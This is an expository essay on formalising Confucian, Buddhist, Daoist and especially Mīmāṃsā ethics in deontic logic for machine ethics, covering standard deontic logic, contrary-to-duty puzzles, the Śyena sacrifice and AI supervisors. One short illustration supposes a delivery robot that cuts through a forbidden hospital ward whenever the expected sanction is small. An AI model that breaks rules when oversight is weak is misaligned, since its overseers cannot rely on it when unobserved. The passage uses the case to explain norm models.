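# Formalising Non-Western Ethical Traditions for Machine Ethics

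## Machine ethics, deontic logic and the three traditions

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral reasoning or moral constraints into artificial agents, such as robots, driverless cars and software that acts on a user's behalf. An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to choose its actions partly on moral grounds. Such a machine need not be conscious.

Machine ethics has taken most of its morality from European philosophy. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative part of the field's work by its source of moral guidance. Their list includes Kant's categorical imperative, several kinds of utilitarianism, Asimov's laws of robotics, traffic codes and surveys of the general public. It has no entry for Confucian, Buddhist or Daoist ethics, and its examples of virtues are Aristotle's. A few researchers have tried to work from those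 three traditions, some using logic and others using models of agents under obligation. The most detailed precedent comes from outside these traditions. Logicians have formalised the theory of commands of the Mīmāṃsā, an Indian school that interprets Sanskrit scripture.

Formalising an ethics means choosing symbols for its central notions, setting rules for deriving one formula from another, and checking that the derived verdicts match those of the ethics. A recent Kantian case shows that this takes many decisions.

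### A Kantian example

Kant's Formula of the Universal Law permits an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can at the same time will as a law for everyone. A maxim pairs an action with a purpose. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, built a logic around this test. The running example is Karli, who wants money to travel and is thinking of promising her friend Jan repayment, with no intention of repaying. Her maxim becomes

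For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

To universalise it, Olson replaces the names with variables. The result is a law under which everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))).

The test supposes that Karli wills this law and her own maxim together, and then looks for a contradiction. It relies on three facts about the world: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it, and nobody believes such promises in a world where anyone makes false ones. Under the universal law, people make false promises, so nobody believes a promise to repay and making one doesn't bring in money. Olson assumes that an agent who wills something also wills what follows from it, so Karli wills that her promise will fail as a means. But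 a rational agent who acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of that purpose, so she also wills that it will succeed. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the same test, because cutting still works as a means when every surgeon does it.

This approach is attractive because it uses no list of forbidden acts. It still relies on moral judgment at other points, and Olson acknowledges most of them. The logic takes the maxim as given, so a murderer who described the deed as destroying a collection of cells might pass. The third background fact is too strong because it implies that one false promise anywhere destroys all trust. Olson notes that real promising survives occasional failures, and that handling this would require quantifiers for "few" and "most". Philosophers also disagree about what kind of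 contradiction Kant meant. Olson adopts the practical reading of Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, on which the contradiction is that the action would stop working as a means if universalised, so the logic captures one interpretation of Kant among several.

The example also assumes a single agent with a will and purposes, an action that can be described apart from its setting, and a rule that is the same for everybody. Kantians would not object to any of these assumptions, but some readers of the Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist texts would.

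### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright set it going as a field in 1951, by noticing how closely these notions resemble necessity, possibility and impossibility. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, gives O, P and F as the customary symbols. Op means that it is obligatory that p, Pp that p is permitted, Fp that p is forbidden. One of the three is enough to define the others:

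- Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory)
- Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory)

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) states them as follows, apart from the choice of letters:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Op → ¬O¬p
- if p is a theorem, so is Op

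The top and bottom lines together yield the rule that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. Suppose q follows logically from p. Then p → q is a theorem, so O(p → q) is one too, and from Op we get Oq. For example, if you ought to feed the cat and the dog, then you ought to feed the cat. But the rule also implies that if you ought to post a letter, then you ought to post it or burn it. This odd result is a version of Ross's paradox.

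The middle line excludes conflicting obligations, so if p is obligatory, its negation is not. This follows from the usual semantics, in which each possible world has a set of worlds that count as acceptable from its standpoint, and Op is true when p holds in all of them. The set must contain at least one world. If p and its negation were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible. The semantics does not require the actual world to be acceptable, so people can fail in their duties, and Op does not imply p.

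*Deontic Logic*, a chapter on the logician Xavier Parent's website, calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard. The main reason is that the system has trouble with duties that arise from one's own or other people's failures.

### When someone has already broken a duty

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once another obligation has been broken. Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he does not go.

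The sentences in this story are consistent, and none follows from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both properties. If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the natural translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The first two formulas give Ot and the last two give O¬t, so the axiom against conflicting obligations makes the set inconsistent. Moving an operator can remove the inconsistency, but it makes one of the sentences redundant. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, and if the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g.

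The remedy is a two-place operator, O(p/q), which means that p is obligatory given q. Bengt Hansson's 1969 semantics ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(p/q) is true when p holds in all the best worlds where q holds. The best worlds overall are those where Jones goes and tells. Among the worlds where he stays at home, the best are those where he keeps quiet. So Og, O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g) can all be true together.

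What Jones should now actually do is a harder matter. It is tempting to argue that he is not going, that he ought to keep quiet given that he is not going, and therefore that he ought to keep quiet. Logicians call this step factual detachment. It is just as tempting to argue that he ought to go, that he ought to tell them given that he goes, and therefore that he ought to tell them, which is deontic detachment. Anyone who allows both without limit gets the contradiction back. Hansson's semantics blocks factual detachment, at the price of making it unclear what a conditional obligation is for if nobody can ever draw the advice out of it. A common compromise lets the conclusion through only when the condition is settled and beyond anyone's power to change, say because the last bus has gone. (Unrestricted factual detachment also generates the gentle murder paradox, in which a future killer acquires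 a duty to kill gently.)

This is a practical problem for a machine that has to act after something has gone wrong. A robot that has failed to keep its distance from a patient still needs a way to determine what to do next.

### Agents, choices and sanctions

So far, O has applied to states of affairs without specifying who must bring them about. STIT logic adds an agent. Its basic formula, [i]p, means that agent i sees to it that p. In the usual model, an agent faces several choices at a moment, each leaving open a range of outcomes, and [i]p is true when p holds in every outcome that i's actual choice leaves open.

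The index distinguishes claims that ordinary language conflates. Let p be "the candle is lit". O¬[i]p requires agent i not to light the candle, but someone else may still light it. O[i]¬p requires i to ensure that the candle stays unlit, if necessary by locking it away.

Even so, putting O in front of [i] does not quite capture what an agent ought to do. In John Horty's counterexample, a man with five dollars can either keep his money or gamble it, and if he gambles he will either win five more or lose what he has. In the best possible outcome he gambles and wins, so it ought to be the case that he gambles, although most people would not advise him to.

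STIT logic also forces a decision about what an agent must be able to do before a duty can bind it. van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". The weakest of the non-normative versions asks only that the duty be free of contradiction, which would allow somebody to have a duty to bring about an eclipse of the moon. In the middle stands the requirement of ability. Writing Oᵢp for "it ought to be the case for agent i that p", and ◇ for "it can now become true that", it reads

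Oᵢp → ◇[i]p.

The strongest version requires control, meaning that the agent can secure either p or its opposite. They do not choose between the ten, but anyone who formalises an ethics in STIT has to, and that choice implies a view of agency. The index is also limited because it records who bears a duty but not to whom it is owed. This is awkward for role norms, which apply to an agent because of its relationship to a particular other, such as teacher to student.

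An agent-based model of obligation simulates several agents as they follow, break, infer or enforce norms. Its basic parts are the agents, the actions open to them, the norms that apply to those actions, and the sanctions for breaking a norm. *Deontic Logic* describes such agents as autonomous, meaning that they take account of social norms when they decide what to do, and may decide to violate them. Sanctions make the system more predictable.

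Suppose a delivery robot can save three minutes by cutting through a hospital ward, but a norm forbids this and the sanction is a ten-minute delay. If monitors catch one violation in five, the expected delay is two minutes, so a robot that only minimises time will break the norm. If they catch two in five, the expected delay is four minutes and the robot will go round. The model predicts what the robot will do, but saying whether it ought to go round still requires something like O. The two approaches overlap in places. For example, the logician Alan Ross Anderson defined Op as the claim that, necessarily, if p fails then somebody is liable to a sanction.

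### Three traditions

Confucian ethics starts from the *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations of Confucius, who lived in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE. Its central virtue is ren, usually translated as humaneness or benevolence. People express and learn ren through li, ritual propriety, which covers funerals, court protocol and everyday conduct such as greeting a neighbour in mourning. Interpreters disagree about whether li is a means to ren or part of it. Confucius accepted a silk ceremonial cap in place of the traditional linen one because it was cheaper, but he kept to the old custom of bowing at the bottom of the ruler's stairs, apparently because he found the newer habit of bowing at the top presumptuous. Many Confucian duties depend on a person's role. When a governor praised a man who had reported his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that in his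 village fathers and sons cover up for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* treats Confucian ethics as a virtue ethics in a broad sense, an ethics that centres on admirable traits and ideals of the person. Roger Ames prefers "role ethics" because he worries that "virtue" brings with it a Western picture of traits that a person could have alone, whereas for a Confucian, being a particular man's daughter may be part of who one is.

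Buddhist ethics is part of a path to freedom from suffering. Lay followers commit themselves to five precepts, against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and drunkenness, and monks and nuns take on many more. Greed, hatred and delusion lead to bad rebirths, and Buddhist texts hold that an act's moral quality lies in cetanā, the intention or volition behind it. Two further teachings make formal work difficult. One is no-self, which holds that a person is a changing stream of events with no lasting owner. The other is emptiness, the Mahāyāna teaching that nothing has an independent nature of its own, which goes with a distinction between conventional and ultimate truth. Scholars also disagree about how to classify Buddhist ethics. Harris (2015), in *On the Classification of Śāntideva's Ethics in the Bodhicaryāvatāra*, reports that Damien Keown and James Whitehill stress its likeness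 to virtue ethics, while Charles Goodman argues that it is consequentialist. Goodman's reading has support in the eighth-century monk Śāntideva, who required a bodhisattva to cause a small pain in order to prevent a great one. This is stronger evidence about Śāntideva than about the wider tradition, whose writers mostly just list rules and virtues. Michael Barnhart, as reported on the blog Love of All Wisdom, avoids the dispute by holding that Buddhists respond to particular situations and have no real theory of ethics. The most troublesome point for deontic logic comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, which says it is unclear whether Buddhist thinkers have a concept of moral obligation at all.

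Daoist ethics comes from two classical Chinese books, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*. Dao means the way, a course of things that fixed names and rules cannot capture. Chad Hansen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Daoism, describes it as a constantly changing network of possible histories. The *Daodejing* favours wu wei, action without strain, contrivance or imposed purpose. It is hostile to moralising, and its nineteenth chapter recommends getting rid of ren so that people will recover their natural affection for their parents. In the *Zhuangzi*, Confucians and their rivals the Mohists each have a fixed scheme of right and wrong, and each calls right what the other calls wrong. The sage holds to neither scheme and goes by what fits the present case. Some scholars read the *Zhuangzi* as sceptical about all such schemes, others as promising wordless access to how things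 are. The book's best-known figure, a cook who cuts up oxen so deftly that his knife never dulls, counts somewhat against the wordless reading, since he says that at a difficult joint he sizes up the problem and warns himself to be careful. The same encyclopedia's entry on Chinese ethics places the *Zhuangzi* close to radical particularism, on which the situation at hand decides what is appropriate. The *Daodejing* is less sceptical and seems to assume a natural goodness that people can recover.

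Choosing a formalism means taking a side in these disputes over labels, even if the modeller hasn't read them. A modeller who takes Buddhism to be consequentialist will look for something to maximise, while one who takes Confucianism to be a role ethics will want obligations indexed to pairs of people. If the *Zhuangzi* is particularist, there may be no general rule to write down.

### The incompatibility objection

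Many complaints about formalising these traditions have the same shape:

1. The formal tool presupposes A.
2. The tradition denies A.
3. So any version of the tradition in that tool misrepresents it.

A might be a lasting agent, an action that can be described apart from its setting, or a name with a fixed meaning. The argument is valid only if A means the same thing in both premises. "Presupposes" must also mean more than "leaves out", because every model leaves things out, and this doesn't imply that they don't exist, just as a street map that omits hills doesn't imply that the area is flat.

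The stolen sheep case in the *Analects* is a good test for standard deontic logic. Let r stand for "the son reports his father". Public justice seems to oblige the son to report him (Or), and loyalty to a parent seems to oblige him not to (O¬r). These two obligations are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Chinese ethics finds in the classical texts a readiness to leave such tensions unresolved. The objection is that the logic must therefore misrepresent the *Analects*.

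One answer is that the axiom against conflicts can be read as applying only to final verdicts, such as what the son ought to do all things considered. On this reading, the logic does not presuppose the disputed claim. It still allows considerations to compete before the verdict is reached, and a logician can represent these with a separate operator.

Another possibility is that the tradition does not deny that obligations must be consistent. Confucius tells the governor that uprightness lies in father and son covering up for each other, and he nowhere adds that the son also has a duty to report the theft of the sheep. He leaves open the reasoning behind this verdict, whether it applies to every crime, and whether somebody should compensate the sheep's owner. These open questions do not give the son contradictory obligations.

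The remaining answer is to find another tool that does without A, which here means a logic without the axiom against conflicts. Dropping that axiom alone is not enough. Suppose Op and O¬p are both true. Since p logically implies "if not p, then q", the consequence rule gives O(¬p → q), and with O¬p that gives Oq. Because q can be anything, a son with two conflicting duties would have a duty to do everything, including burning down the village. So the logician also has to weaken the rules of inference, and then show that they are still strong enough to reason with.

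The three answers need different evidence. Arguing that the tool is not at fault requires examining its semantics, arguing that the tradition is compatible requires reading the texts closely, and proposing a replacement requires producing one that works. In the sheep case, the appeal to the text looks the strongest because the passage contains a verdict. In other cases, another answer may well be stronger.

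### Three things "formalising" can mean

How much the objection matters also depends on the modeller's aim. The aim may be to represent a tradition's reasoning, with or without a machine, so that one formula follows from another where the tradition's own thinkers would draw the inference. Olson's proofs about Karli do this, though Olson offers the logic as a step towards artificial moral agents. For this purpose, a false presupposition is a plain error, like a mistranslation.

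A more ambitious aim is to build a machine that reasons from the tradition. The philosopher James Moor used the term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that represents ethical principles and works out what to do from them. Zhong and colleagues consider such agents the field's main current interest. Besides representing the principles, an explicit ethical agent needs facts about its situation and a way to turn a general verdict into a particular movement.

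One can also try to build a machine whose conduct the tradition's followers would approve of, however it works internally. Moor's implicit ethical agents are like this. A cash machine deals honestly with customers because its programmers made it count accurately, though it contains no representation of honesty. The incompatibility objection is much weaker against this aim, because a driverless car could run on thousands of rules and still behave in a way that a Daoist would find unforced.

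Followers of an ethical tradition may care how an act comes about. Buddhists hold that the moral quality of an act lies in its intention, so outward conduct can be only part of what they would judge. Confucians have a similar reservation about a robot that bows at the foot of the stairs every time, because Confucius asks in the *Analects* what a man without ren has to do with ritual.

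## Mīmāṃsā rules for Vedic commands in deontic logic

Mīmāṃsā is a school of Sanskrit philosophy that mainly studied how to interpret commands. It is separate from the Buddhist, Confucian and Daoist traditions, and its philosophers argued against Buddhist ones. It is a good comparison because a group of logicians and Sanskrit scholars, mostly in Vienna and Toronto, has formalised its theory of duty in a series of papers, adding one kind of command at a time.

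### Reading a text that has no author

The school's founding text, the *Mīmāṃsā Sūtra*, dates from the last centuries BCE. Śabara wrote the commentary that all later authors accepted. In about the seventh century CE, the school split between the followers of Kumārila and those of Prabhākara, and it remained active into the twentieth century. Mīmāṃsā authors studied the Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism, and focused on the parts that prescribe sacrifices.

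Mīmāṃsā scholars believed that the Vedas had no author, so they could not settle a difficult passage by asking what somebody had meant by it. They also believed that the Vedas contained no contradictions and no pointless commands. If two commands seemed to clash, the reader must have misunderstood one of them. The school therefore needed rules for interpreting the text, which it called nyāyas.

Some nyāyas help a reader work out what a command covers. When a ritual instruction tells the sacrificer to wipe "the goblet", he should wipe however many goblets there are, because the word only recalls something the reader already knows about. When another tells him to kill "a piece of cattle", he should kill exactly one, because the singular counts when a command introduces something new. Other nyāyas concern Sanskrit grammar and the meanings of words. *Understanding Prescriptive Texts*, by Freschi,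 Ciabattoni and colleagues, distinguishes both kinds from deontic nyāyas, which concern the structure of duties. One deontic nyāya is that a duty to do something extends to whatever doing it requires.

Nobody in the school drew up a list of deontic nyāyas, so scholars have to extract them from arguments about particular rituals. Freschi and colleagues think these arguments were not just improvised, because each of Śabara's discussions sets out a topic, a problem, a first view, a reply and a conclusion, and most of the argument is over which rule applies. Later jurists also applied the rules to law codes without seeing any need to justify doing so. This is good evidence that the school thought of its rules as general, though their abstract wording is often modern.

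### From a nyāya to an axiom

In *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic*, Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues (2015) built the group's first system, basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL), after considering about 200 nyāyas, some 50 of them deontic. It uses the two-place operator O(φ/ψ) and adds a box, □φ, for "necessarily φ".

One of its axioms starts from a remark of Śabara's. He says that nobody can begin the enquiry into duty before studying the Veda, because the enquiry involves discussing Vedic passages. The group abstracts from this a rule about any two tasks: if a duty to do X presupposes that Y gets done, the duty to do X prescribes Y as well. Next come the symbols. Let φ mean that X gets done and ψ that Y gets done. If X presupposes Y, then φ is never true without ψ, and this is no accident, so the group writes □(φ → ψ). Both duties hold under the same condition, θ. Putting the pieces together gives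 the first of the three axioms for obligation:

1. (□(φ → ψ) ∧ O(φ/θ)) → O(ψ/θ)
2. □(ψ → ¬φ) → ¬(O(φ/θ) ∧ O(ψ/θ))
3. (□((ψ → θ) ∧ (θ → ψ)) ∧ O(φ/ψ)) → O(φ/θ)

Axiom 2 means that two mutually exclusive things cannot both be obligatory under the same condition. It comes from the "half-hen" principle. Freschi and colleagues quote a passage about whether to accept certain texts of lesser standing than the Veda. According to the passage, if the texts lack authority, one must reject them entirely and not keep half a hen. Axiom 3 allows one condition to replace another when the two necessarily coincide. Śabara reasons this way about who should sacrifice. The duty falls on those who have heard the Vedic injunctions, and only the three higher social classes may hear them, so the duty falls on those classes.

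Some of the axioms follow their sources more closely than others. Axiom 3 stays close to Śabara's argument. Axiom 2 generalises a good deal from a remark about textual authority, although the school's insistence on consistency also supports it. Axiom 1 is broader than its source because it replaces "presupposes" with "implies". Posting a letter implies posting it or burning it, but doesn't presuppose this in any ordinary sense. The axiom doesn't distinguish between the two relations, so Ross's paradox still arises in bMDL.

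Other parts of the system come from modern logic. Mīmāṃsā authors had no concept of necessity separate from certainty, so the group took the rules for the box from S4, a standard modal system. (A later paper replaced it with the stronger S5.) The group chose classical logic as the base because a Mīmāṃsā speaker in Jayanta's *Nyāyamañjarī* says that when two claims contradict each other, denying one makes the other known. This principle permits proof by contradiction, which the main rival, intuitionistic logic, rejects. Ciabattoni and colleagues also give a search procedure that always terminates, so a computer can determine whether a formula is a theorem of bMDL.

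### The Śyena sacrifice

The standard test case is the Śyena, a one-day ritual in which the sacrificer offers the drink Soma and which supposedly kills his enemy. The Vedas appear to prescribe it for anyone who wants to harm an enemy, yet the school also accepted the command "One should not harm any living being". Only the ritual's result is violent, not its performance.

With ⊤ standing for a condition that always holds, the case becomes:

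- O(¬harm/⊤): one should not harm any living being
- O(śyena/desire): someone who desires to harm an enemy should perform the Śyena
- □(śyena → enemy harmed): performing the Śyena entails harming the enemy
- □(enemy harmed → harm): harming the enemy entails harming a living being

The obligation operator in standard deontic logic doesn't take a condition, such as the B after the slash in O(A/B). Under standard deontic logic, a person who desires to harm an enemy ought to perform the Śyena sacrifice, and therefore ought to harm a living being. This contradicts the same person's obligation not to harm any living being.

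In bMDL, axiom 1 still gives O(harm/desire), which makes harm obligatory for anyone who desires to harm an enemy. This result is unwelcome, but it does not contradict O(¬harm/⊤). Axiom 2 rules out conflicting obligations only when they have the same condition. Axiom 3 would let the two conditions merge only if everybody necessarily had the desire, and people can lack it. bMDL also has no rule for deriving O(¬harm/desire) from O(¬harm/⊤). An exhaustive proof search confirms that no contradiction follows.

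Ciabattoni and colleagues also describe a model with eight states. The entailments leave four possibilities, each with or without the desire: no harm, harm to someone other than the enemy, harm to the enemy by other means, and harm to the enemy through the Śyena. In the state with no desire and no harm, a person breaks no command. When the desire is present, every option breaks a command, since refraining violates the Śyena command and performing it violates the ban.

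This matches Prabhākara's view that the Veda makes the Śyena obligatory without driving anyone to perform it. The Russian scholar Stcherbatsky dismissed that view as meaningless in 1926. The view has a clear meaning in the model, because the obligation depends on a condition that a person can avoid meeting.

The theorem shows that Prabhākara's reading is consistent once a ban on harm for everybody no longer implies a ban on harm for those who desire it. The Vienna University of Technology claimed more in *Indian sacred texts and the logic of computer ethics* (2018), announcing that the team had proved Prabhākara right all along. A reader who thinks that a ban addressed to everyone must cover would-be killers would add O(¬harm/desire), and the contradiction would return. Prabhākara's rivals also have consistent readings, so consistency alone can't decide between them.

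### Gentle murder

A modern puzzle has almost the same structure. The gentle murder paradox, which the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984, consists of four sentences:

- Smith ought not to kill.
- If Smith kills, Smith ought to kill gently.
- Killing gently implies killing.
- Smith will kill.

In standard deontic logic, four sentences that appear consistent lead to a contradiction. Let k be "Smith kills" and g be "Smith kills gently". The sentences are that Smith ought not to kill (O¬k), that if he kills, he ought to kill gently (k → Og), that if he kills gently, he kills (g → k, which holds by the meaning of the words), and that he kills (k). From k and k → Og we get Og. Because g implies k, the consequence rule turns Og into Ok, so Smith has a duty to kill, which contradicts O¬k.

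van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues, in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy*, point out that Mīmāṃsā authors had been working on the Śyena version of this problem for many centuries. Prabhākara's solution carries over directly. The conditional duty becomes O(g/k) and the ban becomes O(¬k/⊤). Since Smith's killing is a fact but not a necessity, the two conditions do not coincide, and the derivation stops before it reaches a clash.

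bMDL also yields no advice for Smith. Like Hansson's semantics, it has no factual detachment, so the conditional obligation O(g/k) and the fact that Smith will kill do not together imply an unconditional duty to kill gently. The other Mīmāṃsā answers differ from Prabhākara's mainly in their advice for a person who already wants to kill.

### Three answers to the Śyena

Mīmāṃsā authors agreed that nobody should perform the Śyena but disagreed about why. Van Berkel and colleagues give separate logics for Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana, who wrote around the eighth century.

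Prabhākara treats every Vedic command as binding, so the Śyena command obliges anyone who meets its condition. He also takes a desire, in this context, to be an irreversible decision. Someone who has decided to kill has already done wrong, and ought then to perform the Śyena. The command is therefore a contrary-to-duty obligation, like Jones's duty to keep quiet.

For Kumārila, a sacrifice tied to a particular desire is elective. The Veda guarantees that it works, and those who want the result will feel prompted to perform it, but nobody is obliged to. A person who hates an enemy but does not perform the śyena therefore breaks no command. Kumārila's logic has an extra operator, E(φ/ψ), for such sacrifices. No axiom connects E with obligation or prohibition, so E(śyena/desire) cannot conflict with the ban on harm.

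Maṇḍana reduces commands to facts about means and ends. To say that you ought to perform the kārīrī ritual if you want rain is to say that the kārīrī is an instrument for getting rain. In his logic, I(a/r/c) means that action a is an instrument for result r in circumstances c, which requires that:

- whenever c holds, doing a guarantees r
- c is possible
- whenever c holds, the agent can do a
- whenever c holds, the agent can refrain from a

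For Maṇḍana, an obligatory action is an instrument for reducing bad karma, a prohibited action for accumulating it, and an elective sacrifice for some other result, such as rain or an enemy's death. This resembles Anderson's definition of obligation through sanctions, except that Anderson attaches a penalty to failing in a duty and Maṇḍana attaches a benefit to fulfilling it.

On these definitions, the Śyena ritual is elective because it brings about the enemy's death, and prohibited because it entails harm, which brings bad karma. Both are facts about what the ritual does, so they do not contradict each other. A person must still choose between the enemy's death and freedom from bad karma. Maṇḍana held that bad karma is incomparably worse than any worldly result is good, and that no rational person would accept it in exchange for an enemy's death.

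| | Prabhākara | Kumārila | Maṇḍana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the Śyena command | A binding obligation on those with the desire | A reliable method that binds nobody | A fact about what the ritual brings about |
| Formula | O(śyena/desire) | E(śyena/desire) | I(śyena/death/desire) |
| Someone who has the desire but refrains | Breaks the Śyena command | Breaks no command | Avoids bad karma |
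| Why not perform it | Nobody should have decided to kill | The ban on harm binds and the Śyena command does not | Bad karma outweighs the enemy's death |

Kumārila's answer seems to give the best advice, because it gives a would-be killer a blameless option. Prabhākara's formulas offer no such option and don't rank the ones that remain. Maṇḍana's advice is as clear as Kumārila's, but it relies on a comparison made outside his logic, which has no formula for one result being worse than another. Axiom 1 also fails in his system, because an instrument is enough to produce its result, but something the instrument requires may not be. For example, if a ritual brings rain and requires a fire, lighting the fire alone won't bring rain.

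### Why the operators are not interdefinable

Mīmāṃsā authors distinguished forbidding lying from obliging people not to lie, which standard deontic logic treats as equivalent. Fulfilling an obligation brings a reward, while violating a prohibition brings a sanction. An honest person therefore earns a reward if not lying is obligatory, but only avoids a sanction if lying is forbidden. The later logics keep separate operators for the two commands, writing the prohibition as F(lie/⊤) and the obligation as O(¬lie/⊤).

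Permission differs even more from the modern definition. In *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions*, Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) find that for the school and the jurists it influenced, a permission is always an exception to an earlier prohibition or obligation to refrain, and the permitted act is always one that it would be better not to do.

In Kumārila's example, people should not eat at the house of somebody preparing a sacrifice, but they may once the host has bought the Soma. A guest who eats after that incurs no sanction, and one who still declines earns a reward. If P(φ/ψ) means "φ is permitted given ψ", the two rules are O(¬eat/⊤) and P(eat/Soma bought).

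Under this definition, most everyday acts are neither permitted nor forbidden, because no command covers them. An obligatory act cannot be permitted either, because every Vedic command must add something new, and permission to do what one must already do adds nothing. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, whatever is obligatory is permitted.

The main axioms for permission are:

- P(φ/ψ) → (F(φ/⊤) ∨ O(¬φ/⊤)): a permission presupposes a general ban or a general duty to refrain
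- ¬(P(φ/ψ) ∧ O(φ/ψ)): no act is both permitted and obligatory under the same condition
- P(φ/ψ) → Pref_ψ(¬φ): if φ is permitted given ψ, then given ψ it is better not to do φ

The preference in the last axiom applies only when other things are equal. Abstaining from wine while committing a serious crime is not better than drinking wine and harming nobody, so the logic should compare only situations that differ only in the permitted act. The formal definition is too strict if taken literally, because it requires two situations to agree on every formula that is not equivalent to ¬φ. One such formula is φ, and situations that differ on ¬φ also differ on φ, so no pair would qualify. A definition that held fixed only the facts independent of φ would probably capture the intended comparison, which the results below assume.

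Ciabattoni and colleagues test the logic on several known puzzles. One involves a privacy law that forbids collecting personal data without a court order and counts destroying illegally collected data as a defence. Standard deontic logic produces a contradiction as soon as a court issues an order. In the logic they test, the ban holds in general, permission to collect the data holds given a court order, and a duty to destroy the data holds given that somebody has collected it.

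A harder example comes from Sanskrit law, which forbids a Brahmin to work as a merchant. In distress he may do so, but he still may not trade sesame, except to exchange it for grain when he has none for his rituals. The logic represents all of these exceptions consistently, partly because the second ban covers only trading sesame, a narrower act than trade in general. Another axiom requires any ban on a permitted act to have a wider condition than the permission, so the logic could not represent a rule that allowed trade in distress and then forbade the same trade in distress on holy days.

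The paper acknowledges one remaining problem. People usually take "you may have coffee or tea" to mean that they may choose either. If the logic includes this free-choice principle, permission to do φ implies permission to do φ together with anything compatible with it. This is because φ is logically equivalent to "φ and ψ, or φ", and the principle then permits each option, including "φ and ψ". For example, a starving man permitted to eat meat would also be permitted to eat meat and burn down the kitchen.

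The English word "permission" covers much more than the Mīmāṃsā concept. A right to vote, for example, does not imply that it would be better to stay at home, and Ciabattoni and colleagues accept that Mīmāṃsā permissions are not rights. An excuse is a closer modern parallel. Someone who promised to speak at a conference may withdraw if their daughter needs surgery, but they still owe the organisers an apology.

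### Uses in AI systems

Ciabattoni and colleagues have suggested from the start that these logics might help machines. They give the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid hurting someone and needs instructions for limiting the damage. They compare this with the view of a later author, Veṅkaṭanātha, that the Śyena is the best way to kill for someone determined to break the ban on violence. They say that the car would need "suitable extensions" of bMDL. It would need them because in bMDL each of its options would be a violation and none would rank above another, as with the options of Prabhākara's would-be killer.

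Artificial intelligence was a small part of the Mīmāṃsā project, which its funder, the Viennese science fund WWTF, classified as 55% mathematical logic, 40% Indology and 5% artificial intelligence. As late as June 2024, in the conference talk *Normative Reasoning*, Ciabattoni (2024) offered only "preliminary ideas" for applying the findings to autonomous agents.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a "normative supervisor" that Ciabattoni and others built for agents that learn by trial and error. It places a theorem prover inside the agent's control loop, so that the agent complies with ethical rules while otherwise acting on what it has learned. The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions can defeat general rules. This resembles the Mīmāṃsā treatment of permission, but it is a separate formalism,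 so the supervisor is not evidence that Mīmāṃsā axioms work in a machine.

A successor project, TAIGER, aims to combine deontic logic with reinforcement learning. WWTF's *Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules* lists its dates as May 2023 to January 2028 and its budget as €799,570. In Kurier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Ciabattoni said that the team would leave it to ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and practitioners to decide which norms agents should follow. So if Mīmāṃsā ideas enter TAIGER's machines, they will probably contribute ways of handling commands and exceptions rather than the commands themselves.

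### Why this tradition suited the tool

The incompatibility objection has some force against standard deontic logic, which defines permission through obligation. Mīmāṃsā authors denied that this was possible, so the logic misrepresents them. The group used a different logic, which worked because the tradition supplied most of what it needed. Mīmāṃsā authors already had a theory of inference and thought that a body of commands had to be consistent. They also attached each command to a condition that identified the people it addressed, which fits the two-place operator closely. Scholars can test a logic by comparing its results on the Śyena with the arguments that Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana gave.

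A tradition that teaches mainly through stories or examples of good character would provide fewer rules to formalise and fewer verdicts to check. The success of the Mīmāṃsā logics is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on the *Analects* or the *Zhuangzi*.

### What the formulas leave out

Mīmāṃsā authors obeyed Vedic commands because they were in the Veda, and they reasoned about which texts outranked which. If a passage in a lesser text would make a Vedic passage meaningless, the Veda prevails. In bMDL every command has the same form and standing, so the axioms would apply equally well to parking regulations. This makes the logic easier to use elsewhere, but it omits what a believer would consider the reason for obeying. Ciabattoni and colleagues list conflicts between authorities as future work.

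The formalisation also loses the structure of rituals. A sacrifice has a main act and auxiliary acts, and the main act takes precedence when they conflict. Some nyāyas govern the order of steps, such as whether to sprinkle all the grains before threshing any of them. Others govern repetition. Someone who wants several results from an elective sacrifice must repeat its auxiliary acts, but classical logic cannot express this by repeating φ, because "φ and φ" is equivalent to φ. Freschi and colleagues suggest adding operators for time and a second kind of "and".

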